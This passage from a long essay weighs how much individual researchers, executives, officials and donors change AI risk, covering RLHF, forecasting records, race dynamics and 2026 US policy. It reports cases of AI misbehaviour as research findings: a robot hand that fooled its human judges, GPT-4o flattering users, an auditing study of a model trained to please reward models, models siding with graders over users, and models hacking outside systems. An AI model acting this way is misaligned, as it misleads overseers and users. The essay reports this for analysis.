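Many people who want safer AI dislike the way some advocates ask for it. They fear that claims that doom is certain put off the experts and officials whose help a safety law would need. Dated predictions are especially risky. If 2027 passes without anything like the events in *AI 2027*, opponents will quote its title for years, even though it is a scenario whose authors were unsure about the timing.

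Some of Field's experts reacted as these critics would expect. One called the reading "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Techdirt similarly argues that the word "rogue" attributes human motives to software and hides the practical failures behind each incident. A campaign's early victories can also sometimes mobilise the other side, as Teles and Schmitt warn. Liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about extinction in 2023, but they no longer are.

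Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they are saying what they believe. An advocate who thinks extinction is likely but talks only about milder harms is misleading people, and will lose their trust when they find out. Blunt warnings can also make other proposals look more moderate. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, though nobody knows whether support would have been lower without calls for a complete stop. Views that sounded eccentric in 2023 became harder to dismiss once the head of Anthropic was warning that AI agents might take over the internet.

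The two sides may be thinking of different audiences. At Harvard, newcomers moved towards the speaker's view, while experts moved away from it, if they moved at all. If that pattern is real, a blunt message gains support among the public and loses some among specialists, so its net effect depends on which group has more influence over a given decision. For example, a bill in Congress needs votes from many people who have never read about alignment, whereas a laboratory's decision to delay a model depends on a few dozen people who have already heard all the arguments.

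The fear of a partisan split is so far only partly justified. In the YouGov poll reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and about as many Republicans as Democrats wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

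## How much does technical analysis change, and how would we know?

Technical analysts work out how to make AI models safe, or how to tell whether they are. Senators who demand safe AI and executives who promise it both depend on this work. It can lower existential risk if developers adopt an analyst's method, if a measurement changes a decision such as whether to release a model, or if an argument persuades other researchers to switch to a more useful project.

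To judge a method's impact, we need to know whether developers use it, whether it makes models safer than others built from the same starting point, and how soon someone else would have introduced it. The best evidence that a measurement made a difference would be that a company promised in advance to hold back any model scoring above some threshold, and then held one back. To see whether an argument made a difference, we can look for people who changed their work and explained why. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was publicly dismissive of AI risk at first, but later took it seriously and published an analysis of his earlier scepticism. Open Philanthropy went on to fund much of the field, so changing his mind may have mattered more than persuading many other people.

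### How RLHF works

RLHF is a good test case because so many chatbot developers adopted it. It has three steps:

1. A model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). An answer that scores 2 points higher should win about 88% of the time.
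3. Developers then adjust the first model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by the scores, until its answers score highly. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from how the model wrote before.

The method is useful because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't write or define. Its weakness is that the model learns to produce whatever people approve of, including what they approve of by mistake. In the first experiments, in 2017, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which made the human judges think it had succeeded.

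### Christiano's defence

Christiano's credit for RLHF has to be weighed against the contributions of at least four other people. Filan (2021), a podcast interviewer, introduced him as someone who had eventually run OpenAI's language model alignment team, which others led before and after him. By Christiano's own account, he first wrote about the idea behind RLHF in 2015 and began building it at OpenAI in 2017. He considered starting with artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him to use real people. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger team to apply the method to language models. Christiano took over that team when Irving left for DeepMind, and Jan Leike took over when Christiano left in early 2021. Ryan Lowe led the work of turning the results into products.

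Two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, explained why he still thought his work on RLHF had been worth doing. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in the harder problem of what to do when the judges can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Christiano wanted to get the simple version working so that people would work on the harder problem. The solutions he had in mind, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use many of the same techniques as RLHF. He also thinks researchers who have made a simple method work can better judge whether a complicated one could.

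The plan partly failed. Christiano had expected the more advanced methods to show interesting results on fairly small models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger than he thought. He therefore takes seriously the argument that he could have worked on something else and waited for other people to develop RLHF.

### Did RLHF speed up the race?

Many people in AI safety think RLHF did harm, because it turned erratic language models into something companies could sell. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, one critic argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. The critic also said ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that people were impressed mainly because ChatGPT was easy to use and they hadn't noticed how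 good the underlying models had become. He thought training it to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning and a reward model. Christiano had seen tests in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. But OpenAI may have used different data for the two models. The answers that text-davinci-002 imitated also included outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and some people count training on such outputs as a form of RLHF. If they are right, the tests compared two versions of RLHF and can't show what would have happened without it.

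The critic's best example was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which insulted and threatened some users. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, the next best method had produced a chatbot nobody could sell. Another commenter replied that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained without RLHF did not, so Microsoft had probably just trained it badly.

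The two sides came closer once they used numbers. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5%, and Christiano was willing to accept that. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Christiano guessed that without his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020, powerful AI would have arrived a few days later.

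In the formula *at* − *s* from the discussion of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, suppose that each year by which AI arrives early adds one percentage point of risk. Arriving four days early then adds about 0.01 points, and arriving sixteen weeks early adds about 0.3. Even if RLHF deserves all the blame for ChatGPT and Christiano all the blame for RLHF, his work lowered the risk on balance if its safety benefits cut risk by more than 0.3 points. A reduction of that size would be large for one person but small for a method used to train most chatbots.

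Christiano also objected, though he later qualified this, that if ChatGPT added $10 billion of investment, then so did many other things, which together would explain far more investment than there was. But the effects of independent causes don't add up that way, because it is their variances that add. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each push it up or down by $10 billion (100 × 10² = 100²). So the critic's $10 billion figure could be right even if ninety-nine other things mattered just as much.

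Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano's reply, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, is that most science matters by making things happen sooner. That answers the first objection well, but an earlier start also brings the harm forward. The earlier start helps his case only if the extra years were worth more to safety researchers than to companies. They may have been, since RLHF had little commercial value in 2017, but much of the safety research he hoped to do in those years had to wait for larger models.

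### What has RLHF done for safety?

RLHF makes models more polite and less willing to help with obvious crimes. It's much less clear that RLHF would make a very capable model safe, because training on approval also rewards a model for hiding its faults from the judges.

The public saw a mild form of this problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened an older signal that kept flattery in check. The method's effect on safety evidently depends on whose approval the developers reward.

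The same year, researchers at Anthropic tested whether auditors could detect a worse fault. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. This suggests that outside evaluators need more than chat access. But the researchers had planted the fault, and a sceptic objected that a team with the training data could have found it by searching the documents.

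In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, showed that reinforcement learning can unintentionally teach models to please their graders. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. They then taught each copy that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Copies from later in the run sided with the grader more often. Graders in this kind of training are often programs rather than people, so the result applies to reinforcement learning in general, of which RLHF is one kind. The researchers didn't test how models behave after safety training.

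These findings can count for or against Christiano. He worked on RLHF partly because he expected it to produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers, which researchers could study before models became dangerous. Researchers now have such examples. If developers learn from them in time, the early work will look far-sighted. If the same kind of training eventually produces a model that takes control of its own grading, he will have helped spread the method that caused the disaster.

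### Judging analysts by their forecasts

We can't observe how much an analyst changed the risk, but we can check whether their past predictions came true. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022) did this for Yudkowsky, who had recently written as if human extinction were nearly certain. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other smart people who have thought about AI for a long time. Five of his six examples concern predictions or arguments:

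| Yudkowsky's view | When | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology will probably arrive by 2010 and, by default, wipe out humanity | 1999 | Wrong |
| His small team will build an AI that surpasses people, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Wrong |
| A few programmers with little computing power could suddenly create an AI that transforms the world | 2008 | Wrong so far about computing power, unsettled about speed |
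| The existing arguments justify roughly even odds of catastrophe | Early 2010s | Garfinkel thinks the arguments had large gaps |
| Theorems about consistent choice strongly support the case for AI risk | Mid-2010s | Disputed, and Garfinkel later considered dropping the example |

The sixth is that Yudkowsky had not, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken this mixed record into account.

Garfinkel admits that he cherry-picked the examples and that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. This is a serious limitation, because we can learn little from six failures without knowing how many predictions there were. Somebody who makes sixty predictions with 90% confidence, and is right 90% of the time, will get about six wrong. In later comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel explained that he had first chosen the examples as the main beliefs behind each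 stage of Yudkowsky's career, then realised he couldn't defend that description. If the description is roughly right, the failures are more informative than six picked at random, because Yudkowsky had staked years of work on those beliefs.

One of the examples has also changed since 2022, when Garfinkel pointed out that many researchers had stopped expecting AI to improve very suddenly. By September 2026, Christiano was predicting very rapid progress once AI systems could do AI research. Yudkowsky's picture of "a brain in a box in a basement" still looks wrong, because today's AI runs in enormous data centres, but his expectation of rapid progress looks much more plausible than it did.

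The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that cautious people look reliable partly because they make few bold claims. He thought we should look to Yudkowsky for ideas worth taking seriously, but correct for his overconfidence. Ngo said that lowering one of Yudkowsky's probabilities from 90% to 45% would rarely change a funder's decision.

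Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, disagreed. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. If that figure is right, work to prevent catastrophic pandemics matters to humanity's survival in only one world in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. Someone who puts the chance at 50% would value the same work 5,000 times as highly. Shah is right that exact probabilities matter when a funder divides money between causes, but they matter less to a researcher choosing what to study, who is mostly looking for a promising idea.

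The opposite case is a journalist who once mocked the subject. After a 2015 conference where Bostrom, Musk and others discussed AI takeover, the journalist wrote that effective altruists were neglecting the world's poor for speculative worries. In a 2026 essay, the same writer called that judgement a bungle and argued that people who had predicted transformative AI before the transformer existed deserved more trust. The essay also cites the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who at the end of 2024 made very accurate predictions about AI in 2025, erring mainly by expecting the companies to earn less than they did.

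The essay's writer now works for Coefficient Giving, which funds many of these people, and chose the forecasters after seeing how well they had done. The essay is also mostly about whether AI would become powerful, and someone who was right about that could still be wrong about whether AI will escape human control.

### Being right and making a difference

One reader of the 2026 essay accepted that the worriers had been right about AI's progress, but doubted that they had changed much. The reader argued that films such as *The Terminator* had already made the danger familiar, and that companies would have studied the inner workings of their models anyway because customers don't want a product that nobody understands. Others answered that the movement had supplied staff for government safety institutes and independent evaluators, and that doing work earlier is valuable even if somebody else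 would have done it eventually. Neither side had much evidence about what would have happened without the movement.

The impact of an analysis can be unrelated to its accuracy. Norbert Wiener was right in 1960 about the danger of giving machines the wrong purpose, but hardly anyone acted on his warning. Yudkowsky's prediction about nanotechnology was wrong, but it may have done more to create AI safety research than several correct predictions did. Garfinkel believes this mistake was a large part of the reason for founding the institute from which much of the field grew.

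Garfinkel makes the same distinction with a thought experiment. Suppose Yudkowsky had never published anything, and a freak magnetic storm had put all his ideas into people's heads. He would have had no impact, but his predictions would be just as reliable as they are now. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel also says that Yudkowsky's impact so far has probably been very positive in expectation, but he doesn't think this is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's forecasts.

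### What happens when a leading scientist dies

In the studies of scientists' deaths mentioned earlier, economists observed what a field does without one of its leading researchers. For *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay and colleagues chose stars who died suddenly while still active in research, because a star's colleagues can't prepare for a sudden death and it has little to do with how well the research is going. They matched each co-author of a dead star with a similar scientist whose star co-author had lived, and measured how the gap between the two changed after the death.

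The co-authors' output fell by a lasting 5 to 8% on average across 5,267 pairs of star and co-author. Azoulay and colleagues found that the fall was largest for co-authors who worked on topics closely related to the star's. Whether the star was well connected at the main funding agency made no detectable difference. The co-authors' output seems to have suffered more from the loss of the stars' ideas than from the loss of their influence.

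But co-authors are only part of a field. In the 2019 study *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay and colleagues compared the research areas of 452 star scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 with similar areas whose stars had lived. They defined each area by the subject matter of its papers, so that it would include people who had never worked with the star. After a death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the area, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, that increase had fully offset the collaborators' decline. The increase was largest, at about 38%, for papers in the top 1% by citations.

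Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a star who was still alive. But Azoulay and colleagues found that these outsiders did not publish more in total, so they must have moved effort away from other subjects, which offset some of the gain from their arrival.

There are good reasons to doubt that losing a famous analyst would affect AI safety in the same way, hurting close colleagues while the field soon recovered or even improved. One is that AI safety is much smaller. American medical schools alone employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, while one count found about 110 researchers from the AI safety movement who had published in 2019. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields that are organised differently. They note that a dominant figure may help a new field, because shared assumptions let people build on each other's work.

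The studies also measure only what a field loses when a star's work stops. The typical star in the 2019 study died at 61 and left behind more than a hundred papers, so these deaths can't show what the field would have been like if the star had never started. We would need to know that to judge Christiano's or Yudkowsky's whole impact.

RLHF offers a small comparison from within AI safety. OpenAI's team lost its leader twice, first Irving and then Christiano, and the work continued both times, so by 2021 no single person was indispensable to it. But Leike, who took over, had co-written the 2017 paper with Christiano, so the replacement came from the same small circle. The critic of RLHF made a similar point about Anthropic, another early adopter. Many of its staff had come from OpenAI, so its adoption is weak evidence that people outside that circle would have developed RLHF on their own.

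### How much safety work comes from outside the movement?

Strangers would be more likely to fill a gap if many of them already did related work. In 2020 a member of the effective altruism movement tried to estimate how much academics outside it contribute to AI safety. The model starts from 84,000 to 103,000 academics working on AI and calculates what fraction of their work is relevant:

relevant fraction = (*C* × *O* × *L*) + (*S* × *L*).

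Here *C* is the share of academic AI work that aims to make systems more capable, and *O* is the share of that work that also makes today's systems safer. *S* is the share of academic AI work that aims directly at making today's systems safer. *L* is the share of all this short-term safety work that would also help to control far more advanced AI. Because academics are mostly not trying to solve that problem, the model counts their relevant work as 80% less effective than work aimed at it. By this estimate, academics' contribution is at least the same order of magnitude as the movement's.

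The answer depends almost entirely on quantities that nobody has measured. Take 90,000 academics, and suppose that *C* is 90%, *O* is 5% and *S* is 2%. These percentages are invented, but they show how the result moves:

| *L* | Discount for not aiming at the problem | Equivalent number of dedicated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 117 |
| 1% | 80% | 12 |
| 10% | 98% | 12 |
| 10% | 10% | 527 |

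Academics contribute about as much as the movement's 110 researchers under the first set of assumptions, and about a tenth as much under the second or third. The range of discounts isn't far-fetched, since one commenter thought 10% and 98% were both possible. The estimate's author later judged the numbers wrong but the argument sound, which is reasonable if the argument is only that the academic share isn't negligible.

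An alignment researcher who replied to the estimate thought the movement had done about 70% of the valuable work. With the invented percentages above, that would require a discount of about 92%. Research on explaining AI decisions gives some support for a discount that high. Academics have published a great deal of it, but a commenter who was helping hospitals adopt AI believed at least 90% of it had very little value for understanding how the models work. If other subjects are similar, the few people who study advanced AI's dangers directly are harder to replace than the size of the surrounding field suggests.

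## How much depends on who holds the powerful posts?

When a president or chief executive quits, somebody else soon has the job, so to judge that person's impact we have to ask what the likely alternative would have done in the same post. A leading safety researcher's work, by contrast, may stop when the researcher quits. Even when a post matters enormously, who holds it may matter little, because everyone with a realistic chance of getting it might give in to the same pressures.

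### When national leaders die in office

The best general evidence comes from economics. Comparing a country's growth under one leader with its growth under the next is misleading, because growth also affects who is in power. Voters often remove presidents during recessions, and coups are less common when the economy is doing well. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem much as the studies of scientists' deaths did, by looking at leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. They left out assassinations because trouble in the country might provoke one.

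Of the 1,108 leaders in their data, who held power between 1945 and 2000, 57 died this way in countries with good enough figures. For each one, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after it. Growth jumps around anyway, so they needed to know whether it changed more than usual. They calculated a ratio, *J*, which divides the average squared change around a death by what ordinary fluctuations would produce. *J* should be about 1 if leaders make no difference, and it came out at 1.312. The size of the effect is then

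θ = σ √[ (*J* − 1) / (*T*(1 − ρ)) ],

where θ is the extra annual growth under a leader one standard deviation better than average, σ is the normal variation in growth from year to year (about 6 percentage points), *T* is the five-year window, and ρ is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next one's. If ρ is zero, θ is 6 × √(0.312/5), or about 1.5 percentage points a year. Ten years of that would make a country about 16% richer.

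The effect came from autocracies. Among autocrats *J* was 1.621, which gives a θ of about 2.1 points. The effect was strongest where no political parties or legislature constrained the leader. In Mozambique, for example, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after Machel's death. The deaths of democratic leaders made no detectable difference to growth.

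Improvements and declines almost exactly cancelled out across the 57 deaths, so the study gives no reason to assume that a powerful leader is a good one. It's also very hard to tell which leaders helped and which did harm. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found that few were statistically significant. We can be fairly confident that leaders matter in general without being able to say whether a particular one helped.

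The correlation ρ captures how replaceable a leader is. If a ruling party always replaces its leader with somebody similar, ρ is close to 1 and a leader's death changes almost nothing, however much power the leader had. The study therefore detects a leader's effect only when the successor is different. We also want to know whether a successor would be different when we judge the impact of the head of an AI company.

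Jones and Olken's study of national leaders can't tell us how much the head of a company matters, though. A chief executive has to keep investors and staff who can leave, and competes with rivals selling much the same product. By analogy with the autocrats, we might expect a founder with most of the votes, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, to have more personal effect than a hired manager whom a board can dismiss. But only a handful of companies build the most capable AI, far too few for this kind of comparison. Jones and Olken also found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, and warned that wars may be too rare for their method to detect one. An existential catastrophe would be harder still to study this way, because it can happen at most once.

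### Stanislav Petrov's report

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told the next command centre that it was a false alarm. People often cite his decision as a case of one person averting nuclear war.

On his website Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), the arms researcher Pavel Podvig praises Petrov's courage but disputes that conclusion. He says the Soviet Union did not plan to launch its missiles on a warning alone. At most, an alarm would have led to a preliminary command readying the forces to retaliate, and no missiles would have launched until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. The computer had also automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, where at least three more levels would have assessed it. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the mistake.

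Others think the danger was much greater. Petrov later said that if he had reported an attack, nobody above him would have contradicted it. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear strategy, called the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. Podvig's evidence about Soviet plans seems better than Petrov's guess about his superiors, but frightened leaders may not follow plans, and relations between the two countries were terrible that autumn. Podvig concedes that "we simply don't know" what would have happened if Petrov had kept quiet or confirmed the attack.

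Petrov's impact also depends on who else might have been on duty. He thought his civilian training had helped, because his colleagues were professional soldiers used to following orders. If there was a 50% chance that another officer would have reported the alarm as a real attack, and a 2% chance that such a report would have led to nuclear war, then Petrov lowered the probability of war that night by 0.5 × 0.02, or one percentage point. On those numbers, he probably didn't prevent a nuclear war, though very few people have done as much good in a single shift.

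### Would others build it anyway?

Altman suggested to Musk in 2015 that somebody else would build the technology anyway, and many heads of AI companies share that view. Anthropic's more ambitious version is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it's better to have developers who care about safety at the front.

The first version is that a company makes little difference, which would excuse it, and the second is that it makes things better, which would justify it. A chief executive can consistently believe both only if the company makes AI development safer without much changing its speed.

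Whether it changes the speed depends heavily on how many rivals it has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any leading company working alone would take six years on average to build a certain dangerous system, with the same chance of succeeding in any given month. If *n* such companies work independently, the first success comes after 6/*n* years on average. If one of them drops out, the average delay is 6/(*n* − 1) − 6/*n* = 6/(*n*(*n* − 1)) years:

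| Leading companies | Average wait | Extra delay if one drops out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 months | 6 days |
| 5 | 14.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 3 | 2 years | 1 year |
| 2 | 3 years | 3 years |

The excuse would be nearly true if there were twenty companies, but the real number is closer to three, which makes it a bad one. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the US government's voluntary reviews had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

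The true delay is probably shorter because real companies aren't independent. They copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff, so if one closed, many of its engineers would be working for a rival within weeks. A company that is four months ahead can't delay AI by much more than four months by stopping, unless its rivals slow down too. They might, since a company has less reason to rush when nobody is about to overtake it. People who leave a company can also start a new competitor, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

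We can reuse the formula *at* − *s* to test the second version. If a careful company brings dangerous AI forward by six months, and each year of acceleration adds one percentage point of risk, the company must remove more than half a point through its own caution, its research or its influence on others to lower the risk overall. Some evidence suggests that company heads behave differently. According to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic after it refused to drop safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing. A more compliant chief executive might have kept the government's business. But the refusal lowers the risk only if the military can't get the same thing from another supplier, or if it leads other suppliers to refuse too.

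The argument is also somewhat circular when only three companies lead, because each one's "others" are mainly the other two. As with Newton and Leibniz, each may make little difference alone even if together they make a great deal. If each would stop if the others did, they need a way to make and enforce an agreement. The limits Altman and Amodei called for in November 2026 make sense as an attempt to get one. A chief executive who uses the argument while lobbying against any such agreement has a much weaker excuse.

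### Authority on paper

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. The board was free to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of investors' profits. Four of its six members made the decision (the other two were Altman and Brockman), and nobody seriously disputed their legal right to do so.

Altman was back in charge within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Many of them stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter. Three of the four directors who had removed Altman lost their seats.

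Emmett Shear, the second of two interim chief executives, ran OpenAI for a couple of days. That September he had said that if AI was advancing at a speed of ten, it should slow to one or two. We can't tell what he would have done with a year in the job, but a chief executive who tried to slow OpenAI that much would have needed staff willing to stay. Far fewer people could hold the post, and they could do far less with it, than the company's legal documents suggested.

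A better prepared board might have succeeded in removing Altman. This one gave employees hardly any explanation and hadn't secured Microsoft's support beforehand. The episode is also poor evidence about safety in particular, since a law firm's later review found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development.

OpenAI now has a safety committee, chaired by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, with the narrower power to hold back a model until the company has dealt with the committee's concerns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee one of their conditions for letting OpenAI restructure in 2025. The committee's power is probably easier to use than the power to dismiss Altman, because employees are less likely to walk out over a month's delay than over the loss of their leader.

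Kolter has declined to say whether the committee has ever stopped a release. Even if it hasn't, it may have had an effect, since engineers who expect a veto have a reason to fix problems first. But the committee can act only on what it knows. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts that the New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If executives don't pass on warnings like these, Kolter can't use his legal power to act on them. To measure Kolter's own impact, we would need to know of a case in which the committee disagreed with management, and whether another chair would have given in.

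Government bodies can have the opposite problem, where someone outside the chain of command gains power over them. The Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISSI, is formally independent, but according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office. An organisation chart wouldn't show who makes the final decision on its findings.

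### Two state laws

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote two AI safety bills, and the same governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the first and signed the second. The first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers and build in a way to shut them down. After vetoing it, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their recommendations in a milder bill, SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

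Wiener's seat allowed him to write a bill and to try again after losing. California's 119 other legislators could have done the same, but few would choose to after a veto and a fierce lobbying campaign. Without Wiener, the law would probably have come later, if at all. Newsom determined how strong it could be. A governor willing to sign SB 1047 would have made much more difference to the law's contents than another senator like Wiener.

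In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December only after the legislature's leaders accepted changes that dropped the ban, cut the fine to $1 million and brought the law close to California's.

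That makes Bores's counterfactual impact smaller than the law's full effect. SB 53 already required the big developers to publish safety plans. The RAISE Act adds an oversight office and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. A second large state with similar rules may also make it harder for Congress to override them, though this is difficult to measure. Some of the credit for New York's law belongs to Wiener and Newsom, who gave Hochul a model that companies were already preparing to follow.

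A legislator's party can matter as much as the seat they hold. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that White House officials pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to change their AI bills. Some people familiar with the talks took this as pressure to weaken or abandon the bills. Those lawmakers had the same formal powers as Wiener and Bores, but as Republicans they had more to lose by defying Trump, so their bills depended on him even though he had no vote in either legislature.

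### Large donors

A funder can act without winning an election or persuading a board. Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, pledged $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Karnofsky got a seat on the board. He left in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined that year and was one of the four directors who later dismissed Altman. The grant had given Open Philanthropy a say in the company's affairs, but money and board votes weren't enough to keep Altman out when the staff objected.

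The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 is a rough counterpart to the sudden deaths of national leaders. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was financing a large new fund for AI safety and other causes. The fund had committed more than $100 million within months, then stopped almost overnight for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. Open Philanthropy and other donors rescued some of the projects, so the money was partly replaceable. But the remaining donors had to become choosier, and the scandal hurt the movement's reputation, so the effect of the lost money is hard to isolate.

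Within a foundation, the person who chooses the grants may not have the final say either. In 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation stopped supporting several areas that Open Philanthropy's staff had been funding. The staff could still recommend grants in those areas, but they had to find other donors to pay for them. A programme officer's impact therefore comes mostly from choosing better projects than a colleague would have chosen with the same budget. The donors' impact depends on what they would otherwise have done with the money and whether anyone else would have paid.

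### What changed Trump's tone?

On 14 September 2026, Trump dismissed the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" as a hoax and said the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president. Fifteen days later, he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). On 8 November he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the risks were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Anyone who could prove they had changed the president's mind would have a good claim to a large impact.

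Trump may have changed his mind less than these remarks suggest. The day before the hoax post, Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) quoted him as saying "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," although he also complained about "negative forces". Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reports that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails.

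The Accord also requires little of anyone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu says it contains four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and a vague reference to future laws. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Trump had long preferred to let companies police themselves, and the Accord made that preference formal policy.

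#### Advisers

Several reports describe advisers influencing the administration's AI policy. Curi writes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight, while David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, and Emil Michael at the Pentagon were wary of it. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) found in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent had been privately alarmed since the spring. But the White House kept delaying the executive order meant to address the problem, and Bessent could not get it signed despite being one of the most senior people in the government.

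The clearest evidence of one person's influence is a phone call from Sacks. On 21 May, Trump abandoned an executive order on AI after the call, according to two anonymous White House officials who spoke to Politico and whose account appears in TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn* gives much the same account, but it describes the same three factions and may not be independent confirmation. Trump signed an executive order on AI twelve days later, on 2 June, so the call seems to have caused a short delay and perhaps a weaker order. If it caused only the delay, its effect was small.

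#### New models and accidents

Another explanation is that events would have forced any administration to act. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) makes this argument about Mythos, an Anthropic model extremely good at finding security flaws in software. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of academics who study internet policy, has "no doubt" that Mythos inspired the June order, though it describes the administration as wavering between two incompatible views of AI.

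Basu presents the Accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. This fits the Accord's emphasis on controls and audits but doesn't fully explain its timing, because several of those failures were already public when Trump called the danger a hoax. More became public over the next two weeks, which may have affected the timing.

#### The election

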